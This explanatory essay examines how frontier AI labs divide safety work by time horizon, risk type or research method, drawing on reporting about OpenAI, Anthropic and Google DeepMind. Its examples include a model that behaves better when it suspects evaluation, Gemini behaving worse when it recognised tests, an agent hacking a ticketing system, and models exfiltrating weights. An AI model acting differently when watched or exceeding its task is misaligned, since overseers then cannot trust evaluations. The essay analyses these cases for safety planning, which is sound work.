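# Organizing AI lab safety teams by time horizon, by risk type or by research method

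## What do safety teams at AI developers do, and what does a team boundary decide?

AI safety teams are groups of researchers and engineers who try to keep their company's AI models from doing serious harm. The best-known teams are at OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). These companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train models that are among the most capable of the day. Each has more safety problems than one team can handle, so each divides the work. It can divide by time horizon (how far in the future, or at what level of AI capability, it expects the danger), by type of risk (chiefly whether the danger comes from a person using the model or from the model itself), or by research method. Much of this is office administration, but the choice also determines who has to act on a given danger, and sometimes whether anyone does.

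### The work itself

Much of a safety team's work happens during training. A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then train it further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In a job advertisement for a safety research lead, OpenAI lists this technique alongside adversarial training, in which researchers attack a model and then train it to withstand the attacks. The person hired also has to get new methods into the company's core training runs, which other people are responsible for.

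Other staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's technical plan (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes how a company uses them. Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, and set the score at which the ability would become a real threat. Colleagues forecast when a model will reach that score and prepare protections in time. A red team, which attacks a model to find its dangers before others do, then tries to break the protections. Shah and colleagues want the red team kept separate from the people who built the protections, because the two groups may share blind spots if they work together.

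Safeguards are the protections around a deployed model. They include filters that score conversations for likely harm, limits on who may use dangerous abilities, and bans on accounts that repeatedly trigger alarms.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Anthropic says one aim of this work is to catch cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what the model is actually doing. The research can end up in a product. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* how Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers worked on probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, and helped put them into the company's live defences against misuse.

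Finally, someone has to turn these results into advice on whether to release the model, delay it, or release it with more protection. OpenAI's rules for this are in its Preparedness Framework. When the company advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job included working out how a model could cause severe harm, running capability tests and setting risk thresholds.

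### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues sort the dangers into four areas, and much of the field's vocabulary for dividing teams matches theirs.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as a hacker who gets its help with an attack on a power company. Misalignment means that the model itself pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a misaligned model might give confident answers that pass human checking, although it knows they are wrong. This knowledge separates misalignment from a mistake, but "know" has a very broad sense here, so even a bias the model picked up in training counts. An AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.

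Structural risk is the risk of harm from interactions among many people, firms and AI systems, with no single one at fault. For example, a dozen banks might each run a well-behaved trading agent. If all twelve agents sell in response to the same dip in prices, the market could collapse, and fixing any one agent would not prevent the collapse.

Shah and colleagues drew these lines according to the remedy each risk needs. If the user is the adversary, the developer tries to keep the user away from dangerous abilities. If the model is the adversary, the developer treats it as an untrusted insider and monitors it. Mistakes call for ordinary engineering caution, such as testing and a staged rollout. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which no single company can supply. The plan therefore covers misuse and misalignment but not mistakes or structural risks. That is a sensible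 way to limit a paper, but dividing teams the same way can leave a problem without an owner, meaning a team or person who is answerable for it and has the means to act.

The areas also overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and would apply the remedies for both misuse and misalignment to such a case, which works as long as the people responsible for each set of remedies talk to each other.

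### What a boundary allocates

A team boundary is the line that settles which problems, staff, computing power and decisions belong to one team and not another.

Staff may be the scarcest of these. Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of tasks.) In a February 2025 hiring post, Shah called people the team's biggest bottleneck by far and guessed that a modest percentage increase in staff would be worth about ten times the same increase in computing power. According to the post, most researchers on the team pick their own projects, provided they can find collaborators and convince Shah that the work has a decent chance of mattering. Shah's own views drove about half of the team's priorities, by an estimate Shah called completely made up. So a boundary also determines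 whom a researcher has to convince, and the same people would probably do different work under a different lead.

Computing power mattered less to that team, which had no projects delayed by a lack of it. OpenAI, by contrast, pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team in 2023, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). A pledge like that needs a named team to receive it, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024.

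A team boundary can also decide who gets access to models. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) list access to frontier models, and to information about how the company made them, among the reasons to do safety research inside a developer. But anyone who can reach a model's weights could leak them, and Shah and colleagues want few people to have that access on their own authority. The access people need also depends on their work. An interpretability researcher needs access to the model's internals. A red team may need full knowledge of the safeguards, or a copy of the model with the safeguards loosened. Someone drafting rules for the model's behaviour can work without any of this access.

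It is harder to tell who has a say over releases. At OpenAI, several groups have had a say at the same time. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that a restructuring had put all safety governance under one internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. Fortune (2025) reported that a four-person panel above the staff, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can halt releases it finds unsafe. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo quoted by TNW that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. Whether the view of a tester three levels down counts depends on which of these bodies the tester's team reports to, and how late in the process.

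Team boundaries also affect how bad news travels. A worrying result needs only one conversation within a team, but sharing it across a boundary takes a handover, the passing of a finding or task from one team to another. Someone must judge the result worth passing on, and someone on the other team must make room for it among work already planned. People must also feel safe to speak, which no reporting line can ensure by itself. OpenAI fired several safety researchers in 2026, and they argued that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The company defended the decision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

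### Grouping by means and by ends

Organization theorists studied this kind of choice long before AI companies faced it. In *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg listed six bases for grouping people, including skill, output, client and place, and then reduced them to two. An organization can group people by means (the skills they share) or by ends (the results they work toward). For example, a hospital's radiology department is grouped by means, while a breast cancer clinic with its own radiologist, surgeon and nurses is grouped by ends.

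Radiologists who work together in a hospital department correct each other's readings and share an expensive scanner, but none of them is responsible for whether the patient gets well. A clinic is responsible for that, but its lone radiologist has no other radiologist nearby to consult. Mintzberg pointed out that a unit usually gets a common supervisor, shared resources and common measures of performance, and that its members talk to each other more. Most of what a team boundary allocates in an AI company follows from these effects.

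Teams built around a research method, such as interpretability, are grouped by means, while teams built around a risk are grouped by ends. A misuse team, for example, succeeds if people fail to do harm with the model, whatever tools the team uses. Risk teams don't fit this category perfectly, because Shah and colleagues defined their risk areas by shared remedies, so a misuse team will also tend to share a toolkit. A team for one subject, such as biological weapons, fits better.

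A time horizon doesn't fit well under either means or ends. Mintzberg's six bases for grouping include time, but there it refers to shifts, such as a day crew and a night crew doing the same job. A team working on the dangers of much more capable future AI shares an end but no single skill, and nobody can check this year whether it has achieved that end. Such a team therefore tends to need a second grouping principle within it. In early 2025 Google DeepMind's AGI safety team had two main branches. AGI Alignment was grouped by means, bringing together methods such as interpretability and amplified oversight (the company's name for scalable oversight, or methods that help people judge AI work too difficult to check unaided). Frontier Safety was grouped by its end, which was to develop and apply the company's framework for severe risks.

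### One finding under three designs

An invented case shows how the designs work in practice. Two weeks before a release, a tester sends a new model 100 requests for malware, software built to damage or break into computers. The model refuses 98 of them. The tester then hides the same requests in what looks like ordinary programming work, with realistic file names and no hint of a test. This time the model refuses only 70 and writes working malware for the other 30. In the first round, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated.

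The tester has learned that the model can write working malware and that it behaves better when it suspects a test. Together, these findings mean that the 98% refusal rate, which the company was about to rely on, is no guide to how often the model will refuse in real use.

If the company divides by time horizon, the malware goes to the team for current products, because customers will have the model in two weeks. That team will want to train the model to refuse the disguised requests too, and to add a filter. The suspicion of tests seems to belong more to the team that studies future systems, since a model that behaves well only under observation is an early version of what that team fears most. The product team may want the behaviour gone by the release date, while the future-systems team may want to keep a copy of the model and find out where the behaviour came from. The future-systems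 team also has a technical reason to object to a quick fix, since Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor's alarms as a training signal can teach a model to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

Under a division by risk type, the misuse team handles the malware requests, because the danger comes from the person asking. The misalignment team handles the model's suspicion that it is being tested, because that danger comes from the model itself. The misuse team's figures are reliable only if the model acts the same way in tests as outside them, but the misalignment team has the evidence that it may not. If nobody shares that evidence, the misuse team can patch the 30 failures, rerun its usual test, see 99 refusals and report success.

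Teams divided by method would treat the result first as a measurement problem, so the evaluation team would keep it and build more realistic tests. Interpretability researchers could look for internal signs that the model has recognised an evaluation, training staff could work on the refusals, and safeguards engineers could tune the filter. This work is useful and specialists would do each part, but no team would have been asked whether the model should be released in two weeks. Nobody would address that until someone gathered the teams' work for whoever decides on release.

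The finding would not automatically be lost under any of these designs, but the design affects who hears about it first and who has to pass it on. The case is more realistic than it may look, though real models do not always err in the same direction. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised an evaluation, because it took the exercise as a test of its strategic ability. A team that looked only for suspiciously good behaviour would have missed that.

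### The units in late 2026, and their size

All three companies mix the designs. OpenAI came closest to organizing purely by time horizon in 2023, when it replaced its trust and safety division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). It has rearranged them several times since. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. OpenAI denies this, but TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes it as undisputed that senior staff now lead the work by subject. The table's other OpenAI rows rest on Kolter's testimony earlier in 2026 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as summarised in Hayden Field's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (The Verge, 2026). The Anthropic rows draw mainly on the team descriptions in Anthropic's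 *Research*. The last column is an interpretation, because none of the companies labels its teams this way.

| Company | Unit | Work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, under head of safety Saachi Jain | Dangerous capabilities in each subject | Risk type |
| OpenAI | Safety systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Method; in 2023, time horizon |
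| OpenAI | Alignment | Training models to fit human values | Method and risk type |
| Anthropic | Alignment | Risks from models, and keeping future ones honest and harmless | Risk type, with some time horizon |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | How models work internally | Method |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team | Stress tests in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomy | Method, sorted by risk |
| Anthropic | Safeguards | Protections around deployed models | Risk type (misuse) |
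| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment | Severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of the company covers | Time horizon |
| Google DeepMind | Interpretability and Amplified Oversight, within that team | Reading model internals; helping people supervise stronger AI | Method |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety | Assessing and governing severe risks | Risk type |

Some of these units are also part of larger ones. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is in the Anthropic Institute, along with Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI, and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effect on jobs. The latter two come closest to being responsible for structural risk, although their descriptions are about studying it. Frontier Safety at Google DeepMind has expanded beyond its original team, and Shah and Farquhar now describe it as spread across a huge number of teams at Google.

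The sizes of these teams are harder to establish than their names. Kolter's testimony put the number of people working on safety at OpenAI at about 200. The last public figure for Google DeepMind's AGI safety team is from August 2024, when a team member wrote that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. That range excluded colleagues who worked on present-day safety. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it is probably larger now, but the July 2026 hiring post gives no headcount. For Anthropic there is only a guess by an outsider, Shah, who thought in February 2025 that its safety team was likely substantially larger than Google DeepMind's.

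The counts of 200 at OpenAI and 30 to 50 at Google DeepMind cover different work, so they don't show that OpenAI cares four to seven times as much about safety. Kolter's count for OpenAI included guardrails, policy writing and investigations, while the Google DeepMind count covered one team with a long horizon. Industry-wide totals have the same problem. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. OpenAI's 200 alone would fill much of that flight, so Olson and Kolter may have been counting different jobs.

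## How does dividing teams by time horizon work, and what does it miss?

A company that divides its safety work by time horizon assigns one team to the models people already use and other teams to the models it expects to build later. The clearest case is OpenAI in late 2023, when it had a team for each of three stages of AI capability. OpenAI has since closed the team with the most distant horizon, along with two smaller teams concerned with the arrival of AGI, which gives some idea of where the design fails.

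### OpenAI's three teams

OpenAI set up a team for the most distant danger first. In July 2023 it created Superalignment to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which the company thought could arrive within the decade. OpenAI argued in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that reinforcement learning from human feedback works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model wrote a million lines of code that no engineer could follow, human ratings of that code would teach the model very little about what people want. OpenAI concluded that its existing methods would not scale to superintelligence and gave the new team four years to find some that would.

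The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then give it a great deal of computing power to do much of the remaining work. That only helps if the AI researcher is trustworthy, so the plan also included AI models that would help people check its work, and automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal computations. To test those checks, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the checks caught them.

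Preparedness followed in October, under the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry. OpenAI made it responsible for capability tests and internal red teaming of frontier models, from the company's next models to those with AGI-level abilities. Safety Systems handled the models that customers were using or soon would be. OpenAI (2023) described that team's job, in an update for that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain, as making sure the company's best models "can be deployed safely".

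The Preparedness team had the most detailed rules. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), OpenAI asked the team to track catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. The team would score models from low to critical on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with protections in place, and would keep developing it only if it scored high or lower.

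OpenAI argued for looking ahead because some protections, such as security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model, take a long time to build. A company that waits for a positive test before working on them will start too late. In the framework's example, the Preparedness team discovers a better way of prompting models, redoes its forecasts, and finds that a model still in training will reach the critical level for cyberattacks within six months. The team asks for an urgent review, and the company stops developing the model until it has protections that bring the score down. People who work full time on complaints about the current ChatGPT probably wouldn't have made that forecast.

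In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked the distinction between the three tasks because they need different solutions. He thinks the methods that work best on today's models will probably fail on later ones, while a solution for later models will sometimes help with today's. If he's right, a single team that always starts with the current problem could get very good at methods that will soon stop working.

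The teams were also divided by who does the harm. In a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) explained that Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, Superalignment about bad AIs doing bad things to people, and Preparedness about bad people doing bad things with AI. Safety Systems and Preparedness are hard to distinguish from that description, except that Preparedness also studied how the danger would change over time. OpenAI's division by horizon therefore included a division between misuse and misalignment, but not a neat one, because Preparedness also tested whether a model could copy itself out of the company's control, which could happen without anyone misusing it.

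### The older quarrel over near-term and long-term AI

Researchers were arguing about near-term and long-term AI before any of these teams existed. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists wanted attention for problems AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms and lost privacy, and some of them saw superintelligence as a distraction. Some futurists thought long-term AI mattered far more than any other problem. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, since nobody can work productively on that problem before people have set foot on the planet.

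Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the two labels run four different questions together:

- how advanced the AI is
- how far in the future its effects on society lie
- how certain and well understood those effects are
- how extreme they are

People usually use "near-term" to mean current AI with immediate and fairly well-understood effects, which may be large or small, and "long-term" to mean very advanced AI with distant, speculative and enormous effects. But how advanced the AI is and the timing, certainty and size of its effects can combine in other ways, and each is a matter of degree.

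The bundling leads people to misidentify what they disagree about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom had never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Bostrom and Etzioni really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to succeed, which a survey about dates can't settle.

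Some problems are also missed because they fit neither package. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted more work on what AI might do to different parts of society in five to ten years, and on systems more advanced than today's but nowhere near superintelligence. They also asked about the lasting effects of current AI, such as inequality that today's algorithms might make permanent. A company that divides its teams by the capability of the model can easily miss that kind of harm. For example, people might slowly come to rely on a chatbot for decisions they used to make themselves. The chatbot belongs to the current-models team, but the damage might take ten years to show, and a team that has to get the next release out safely has little reason to follow the same users for that long. When OpenAI founded Superalignment, it left overreliance and economic disruption to existing work elsewhere in the company.

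Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, thought that presentists, who focus on near-term concerns, and futurists, who focus on long-term ones, would each benefit from reading the other's work. Futurists should care about the research directions, policies and partnerships that people settle on now because these could shape what happens with much more powerful AI. Presentists could use the futurists' forecasts and contingency plans.

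The two camps may be able to cooperate without settling their argument. *Bridging the gap* borrows a legal idea, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In an AI company, one researcher might want a better monitor because customers are misusing the model this week, and another because a future model might try to deceive its developers. They can build the same monitor, though they might still disagree about which of them should get the next engineer.

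### The argument for a protected unit

The usual reason for separating the two kinds of work, despite their close connection, is that urgent work crowds out work that can wait. A team responsible for both will nearly always put a filter needed for Thursday's launch ahead of an experiment about a model that doesn't exist yet. The same thing will happen the following week, so the experiment may never get done, even if nobody decides against it.

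Established companies face a version of this problem when they try to launch something radically new while still running their old business. In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman studied 35 such attempts by 15 business units in nine industries and sorted them by where the company had put the people. Seven projects stayed inside the ordinary departments. Nine used teams drawn from several departments, which worked inside the established organization but outside its management hierarchy. Four had independent teams outside both the organization and the hierarchy, with little support from senior management. The other 15 used a design O'Reilly and Tushman called ambidextrous, in which the new venture had its own staff, processes and culture, but its head belonged to the senior team that also ran the old business.

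More than 90% of the ambidextrous ventures met their goals. Only a quarter of the projects inside ordinary departments produced a real innovation, and none of the 13 projects organized in other ways did. Eight projects switched to the ambidextrous design partway through, and seven of them then did substantially better. Three abandoned the design, and two of those did substantially worse.

That result is lopsided, but it comes from only 35 cases, and the companies chose the designs themselves. A company that gives a venture its own unit and a senior executive's attention may already have good reason to believe in it. More importantly, a venture eventually finds out whether customers will buy its product, while Superalignment was working on a problem that might not arrive for years and had nothing comparable to sales for judging its progress.

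Still, the study suggests that separation alone isn't enough, since all four of the isolated teams failed. Senior leaders also have to stay connected to the unit and care about it. Superalignment had that connection at first, because one of its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, was an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist. The other, Jan Leike, was the company's head of alignment. But a connection that depends so heavily on one executive ends when that executive leaves.

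### What Superalignment produced

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues, examined what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises, as people would be with a superintelligence. Nobody had a superintelligence to experiment on, so the researchers used a small AI model in place of the humans and had it supervise a more capable model.

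The researchers first trained the small model, roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on questions with correct answers. It then answered a new set of questions and got many wrong. They used these answers, including the wrong ones, to train a much stronger model, GPT-4 before any chat training. They also trained a copy of the strong model on the correct answers to see how well it could do without errors in its training data.

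A strong model that simply copied its teacher would learn all the teacher's mistakes. The researchers measured how far it did better than that:

share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, and the strong model gets 90% right after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% right after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

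The students usually outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, with the widest difference in size between teacher and student, ordinary training typically recovered about a quarter of the performance gap. Changing the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed, raised that to nearly 80%. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap on the task closest to OpenAI's business, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer.

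A strong model probably already knows a lot about such a task from its training, so the weak teacher only has to guide it. This also limits what researchers can infer about superintelligence from the experiment. GPT-4 had read many human answers to similar questions, but a superhuman model might face tasks that no human has done. It might also be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. Burns and colleagues acknowledged both problems.

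A product team probably wouldn't have run this experiment in 2023. People could still judge most of what ChatGPT wrote, so the company had no immediate need for a way to train models with less capable judges. The experiment is also a partial answer to Ng's point about Mars, because it let researchers use existing machines to study a question about one nobody had built.

### How the far-horizon teams ended

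OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than one year into the team's planned four years. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever and Leike resigned that month and that the company moved the remaining members into its wider research efforts. The team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, according to half a dozen people who spoke to Fortune (2024).

Many of its researchers left as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on governance, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by his estimate only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there remained by August 2024. Those who left include Burns and two coauthors on the weak-to-strong experiment. With Sutskever and Leike, at least five of its twelve authors had gone within nine months of publication. Kokotajlo thought people had been "individually giving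 up" over the year, so the closure wasn't the only cause. Some who stayed moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced this in October 2024 when he resigned. OpenAI moved the team's economists to its new chief economist and spread the other staff around the company. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Brundage's job had already shrunk. It once covered methods for safety testing and current questions of AI governance, but other senior people took over the near-term policy work until he was left with only the handling of a possible superhuman AGI. Far-horizon teams seem particularly vulnerable to this, because whenever one of their subjects becomes urgent, someone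 with more immediate responsibilities has a good case for taking it over, and the team's remaining work looks less and less necessary.

Mission Alignment was an even smaller team, which OpenAI created in September 2024 to promote its mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone, and disbanded in early 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's seven employees moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". AIChief reported that an OpenAI spokesperson called this a routine reorganization and said the staff would keep doing similar work. Mission Alignment had less of a research programme than Superalignment, so its closure is weaker evidence about whether long-horizon research can survive in a company.

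OpenAI usually answers criticism of these closures by saying that the work continues elsewhere. Kolter testified in 2026 that other teams do some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. That may well be true, but "some" could mean most of it or very little, and a closed team has no budget or headcount for outsiders to check.

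### Three gaps

Some of this trouble was particular to OpenAI, which had a boardroom crisis in November 2023 and stood to make a lot of money from ChatGPT. But dividing teams by time horizon has weaknesses that would show up even in a company without those pressures.

The most obvious problem with dividing teams by time horizon is that each model has to pass from one team to another. A model still in training this autumn belongs to the future-models team, but when the company releases it in spring, it moves to the current-models team, even if it has barely changed. By then the future-models team has tested it for months and knows it best. If those testers move with the model, fewer people are left to examine the next one, but if they stay, the current-models team has to rely on a report instead of the testers' hands-on experience. The company faces this handover with every generation of models.

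OpenAI's boundary moved in this way. Preparedness and Safety Systems were separate in 2023, but a later job advertisement, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, lists Preparedness under Safety Systems, and SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025 that the next head of preparedness would also be part of Safety Systems. In 2026 it became unclear whether Preparedness still existed as a team. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. While that was true, the people testing for catastrophic abilities and the people protecting ChatGPT could work on fairly different problems, but they are working on the same problem once ChatGPT itself might help someone build a weapon. That would be a sensible reason to put one team inside the other, although it may not have been OpenAI's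 reason.

Another gap is that nobody has to use the far-horizon team's research. When OpenAI announced Superalignment, it expected "many teams to contribute", from developing methods to scaling them up for deployment, but it didn't name one that had to make a method work in a product. Preparedness's findings had a route to a decision, because the team sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board, and a bad enough score would stop a model's release. There was no similar process for adopting a promising safety method, which depended on someone on a product team being interested.

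Work on long-term risks sometimes helps with current models. Goldman writes that researchers worried about future AGI came up with some of the most effective ways of controlling current models, such as keeping them from writing malware. Superalignment wanted methods like AI-written critiques, which help people notice flaws in a model's work, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* mentions using them to train a next-generation model. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh hoped for this kind of exchange between near-term and long-term researchers. Since it can happen even when no one is obliged to arrange it, the lack of an obligation is a weakness rather than a fatal flaw. But research that depends on goodwill is likely to be delayed longest when a launch is close.

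Problems that fall between the near and long term have a different difficulty, because two teams each own half of them. OpenAI's 2023 framework required dependable evidence that a model near the critical level would not start critically dangerous tasks unless told to. The Preparedness team kept the scorecard and so needed that evidence, but the people who knew most about whether a model's aims could be trusted were on the Superalignment team, which had been told to think about superintelligence. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) reported OpenAI's promise that the two teams would work together on tracking such risks. Each could still regard the job as mostly the other's. Preparedness could leave aims to the alignment researchers because its own job was to measure abilities, and those researchers could set the problem aside because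 a 2024 model was not a superintelligence.

Such problems have since occurred. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that a model built to work alone for long periods had misbehaved during internal use in ways its existing tests had missed. The three-team arrangement had ended long before, so it can't be blamed. But the 2023 remits would have fitted this case badly, since the model was neither a superintelligence nor a product that customers were using.

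### If progress is gradual

OpenAI has changed its view of how AGI will arrive, which makes a far-horizon team seem less necessary. It used to expect a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. *How we think about safety and alignment* now describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI arrives in a single leap, today's models are mainly practice for that moment, and a company should handle them with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release GPT-2. If AGI arrives in many steps, the best way to make the next system safe is to release the current one carefully and learn from what goes wrong.

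Prunkl and Whittlestone noticed that people's priorities depend on how they expect AI to progress. Someone who expects fast or sudden progress will think that preparing for advanced AI is urgent, while someone who expects slow progress will think there is time to solve today's problems first. These beliefs also affect how a company should organize its teams. If the company learns from each system how to handle the next, the people who study future risks should work closely with the people who run the current product, because a separate superintelligence team would be cut off from its best evidence.

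The dates don't strongly support the idea that OpenAI closed Superalignment because it had changed its mind about how AGI would arrive. In December 2023, when the team was five months old, the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, written for a US Senate forum, already credited gradual release with much of what the company understood about safety. OpenAI evidently saw no contradiction between gradual release and having a Superalignment team.

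Learning from the current system works if the next system fails in similar ways and the first bad failure is small enough to learn from. Those conditions may not hold. Mowshowitz thought the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach was that it might fail to anticipate problems in the most dangerous situations, when something changes abruptly. Testers get little practice at catching deception from a model that can't deceive them. A team that takes its work from last month's incidents will not get around to preparing for failures that haven't happened yet, so someone else has to.

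Researchers need to start early even when progress is gradual. If a defence takes two years to develop and a new generation of models comes out every six months, they have to begin work four generations before anyone needs the defence. They could apply what they learn from the current system in time for the next generation only if the defence took less than six months to develop. OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it gave Preparedness the job of forecasting, and Superalignment's four-year programme applied the same idea on a longer scale.

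OpenAI still says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this will take more technical work. A protected team isn't the only way to get that work done. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team also has a long horizon, and its work on probes helps protect current models, so a team can work on distant problems and still be useful to its colleagues. But a company that closes a protected team should be able to say who now has time to do its work. Brundage, whose job had been to get OpenAI ready for AGI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree.

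## How does dividing teams into misuse and misalignment work, and what does it miss?

A company can also divide its safety work by the source of harm, with one team working on misuse by people and another on misalignment in the model. This avoids the handover required when teams are divided by time horizon, because a team that studies criminals can follow the same model from training to release and afterwards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both plan much of their safety work this way. The division works best when there is a clear adversary, but some of the worst harm that people have linked to chatbots so far didn't involve one.

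### Two kinds of defence

Suppose a criminal wants a model's help to break into a hospital's computers. The misuse team first tests whether the model is any good at such attacks, and can stop there if it isn't. If it is, the developer uses refusal training, filters and customer vetting to keep the criminal from using that ability. Shah and colleagues add that the developer has to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, because anyone who has them can easily retrain the model to drop its refusals.

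All of these defences have weaknesses. People keep finding jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to answer something it should refuse, for example by hiding the request inside a maths problem. Shah and colleagues doubt that training alone will ever stop them all. They point to image recognition, where an attacker with full access to a system can still fool it easily, despite more than 9,000 papers about similar attacks. A model that refused everything would be safe from misuse, but nobody would want to use it. Much of the work is therefore telling the criminal apart from the hospital's own security staff, who may ask for the same thing.

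With misalignment, there is no malicious user for the developer to block. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to take seats that other people have already booked. The customer's request was harmless, so a filter on requests wouldn't catch the problem and banning the customer would make no sense, which means the developer has to change the model.

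That brings back the Superalignment team's problem of how people can judge a model more capable than they are. One proposal is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers while a person decides which is right. The developer also has to train the model on unusual situations, because it may behave well only in familiar ones. If these measures fail, the developer treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access, logging its activity and using another AI system to monitor it.

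Shah and colleagues also point out that misalignment, unlike misuse, is a property of the model, so researchers can in principle find it by studying the model alone. Code that breaks into a network is a useful service if the network's owner ordered it but a crime if a stranger did, and researchers can't tell which it is from the model. A misuse team therefore needs people who know about customers, criminals and policy, while a misalignment team can consist mostly of machine learning researchers.

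Success against misalignment can also make misuse more dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that nobody could use a very powerful AI system to seize control of a country if the system ignored their orders. Making it obedient removes that obstacle. They think many current alignment methods plausibly have this effect, though they accept that methods without it are possible in principle. Their argument is about future AI that surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking, and they expect at most a milder version of the problem with current models.

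How much this tension matters inside a company depends on whose wishes the model follows. Shah and colleagues define both risks by what the developer intended. A model aligned in that sense should refuse to help criminals, so most of the tension disappears for ordinary customers. It remains if someone planning misuse works for the developer or runs it, and a misuse team focused on monitoring customers probably won't be watching for that.

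### Google DeepMind's four areas

In Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues divide harms into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. But they say this is "not a categorization", because some harms fit several areas and others fit none.

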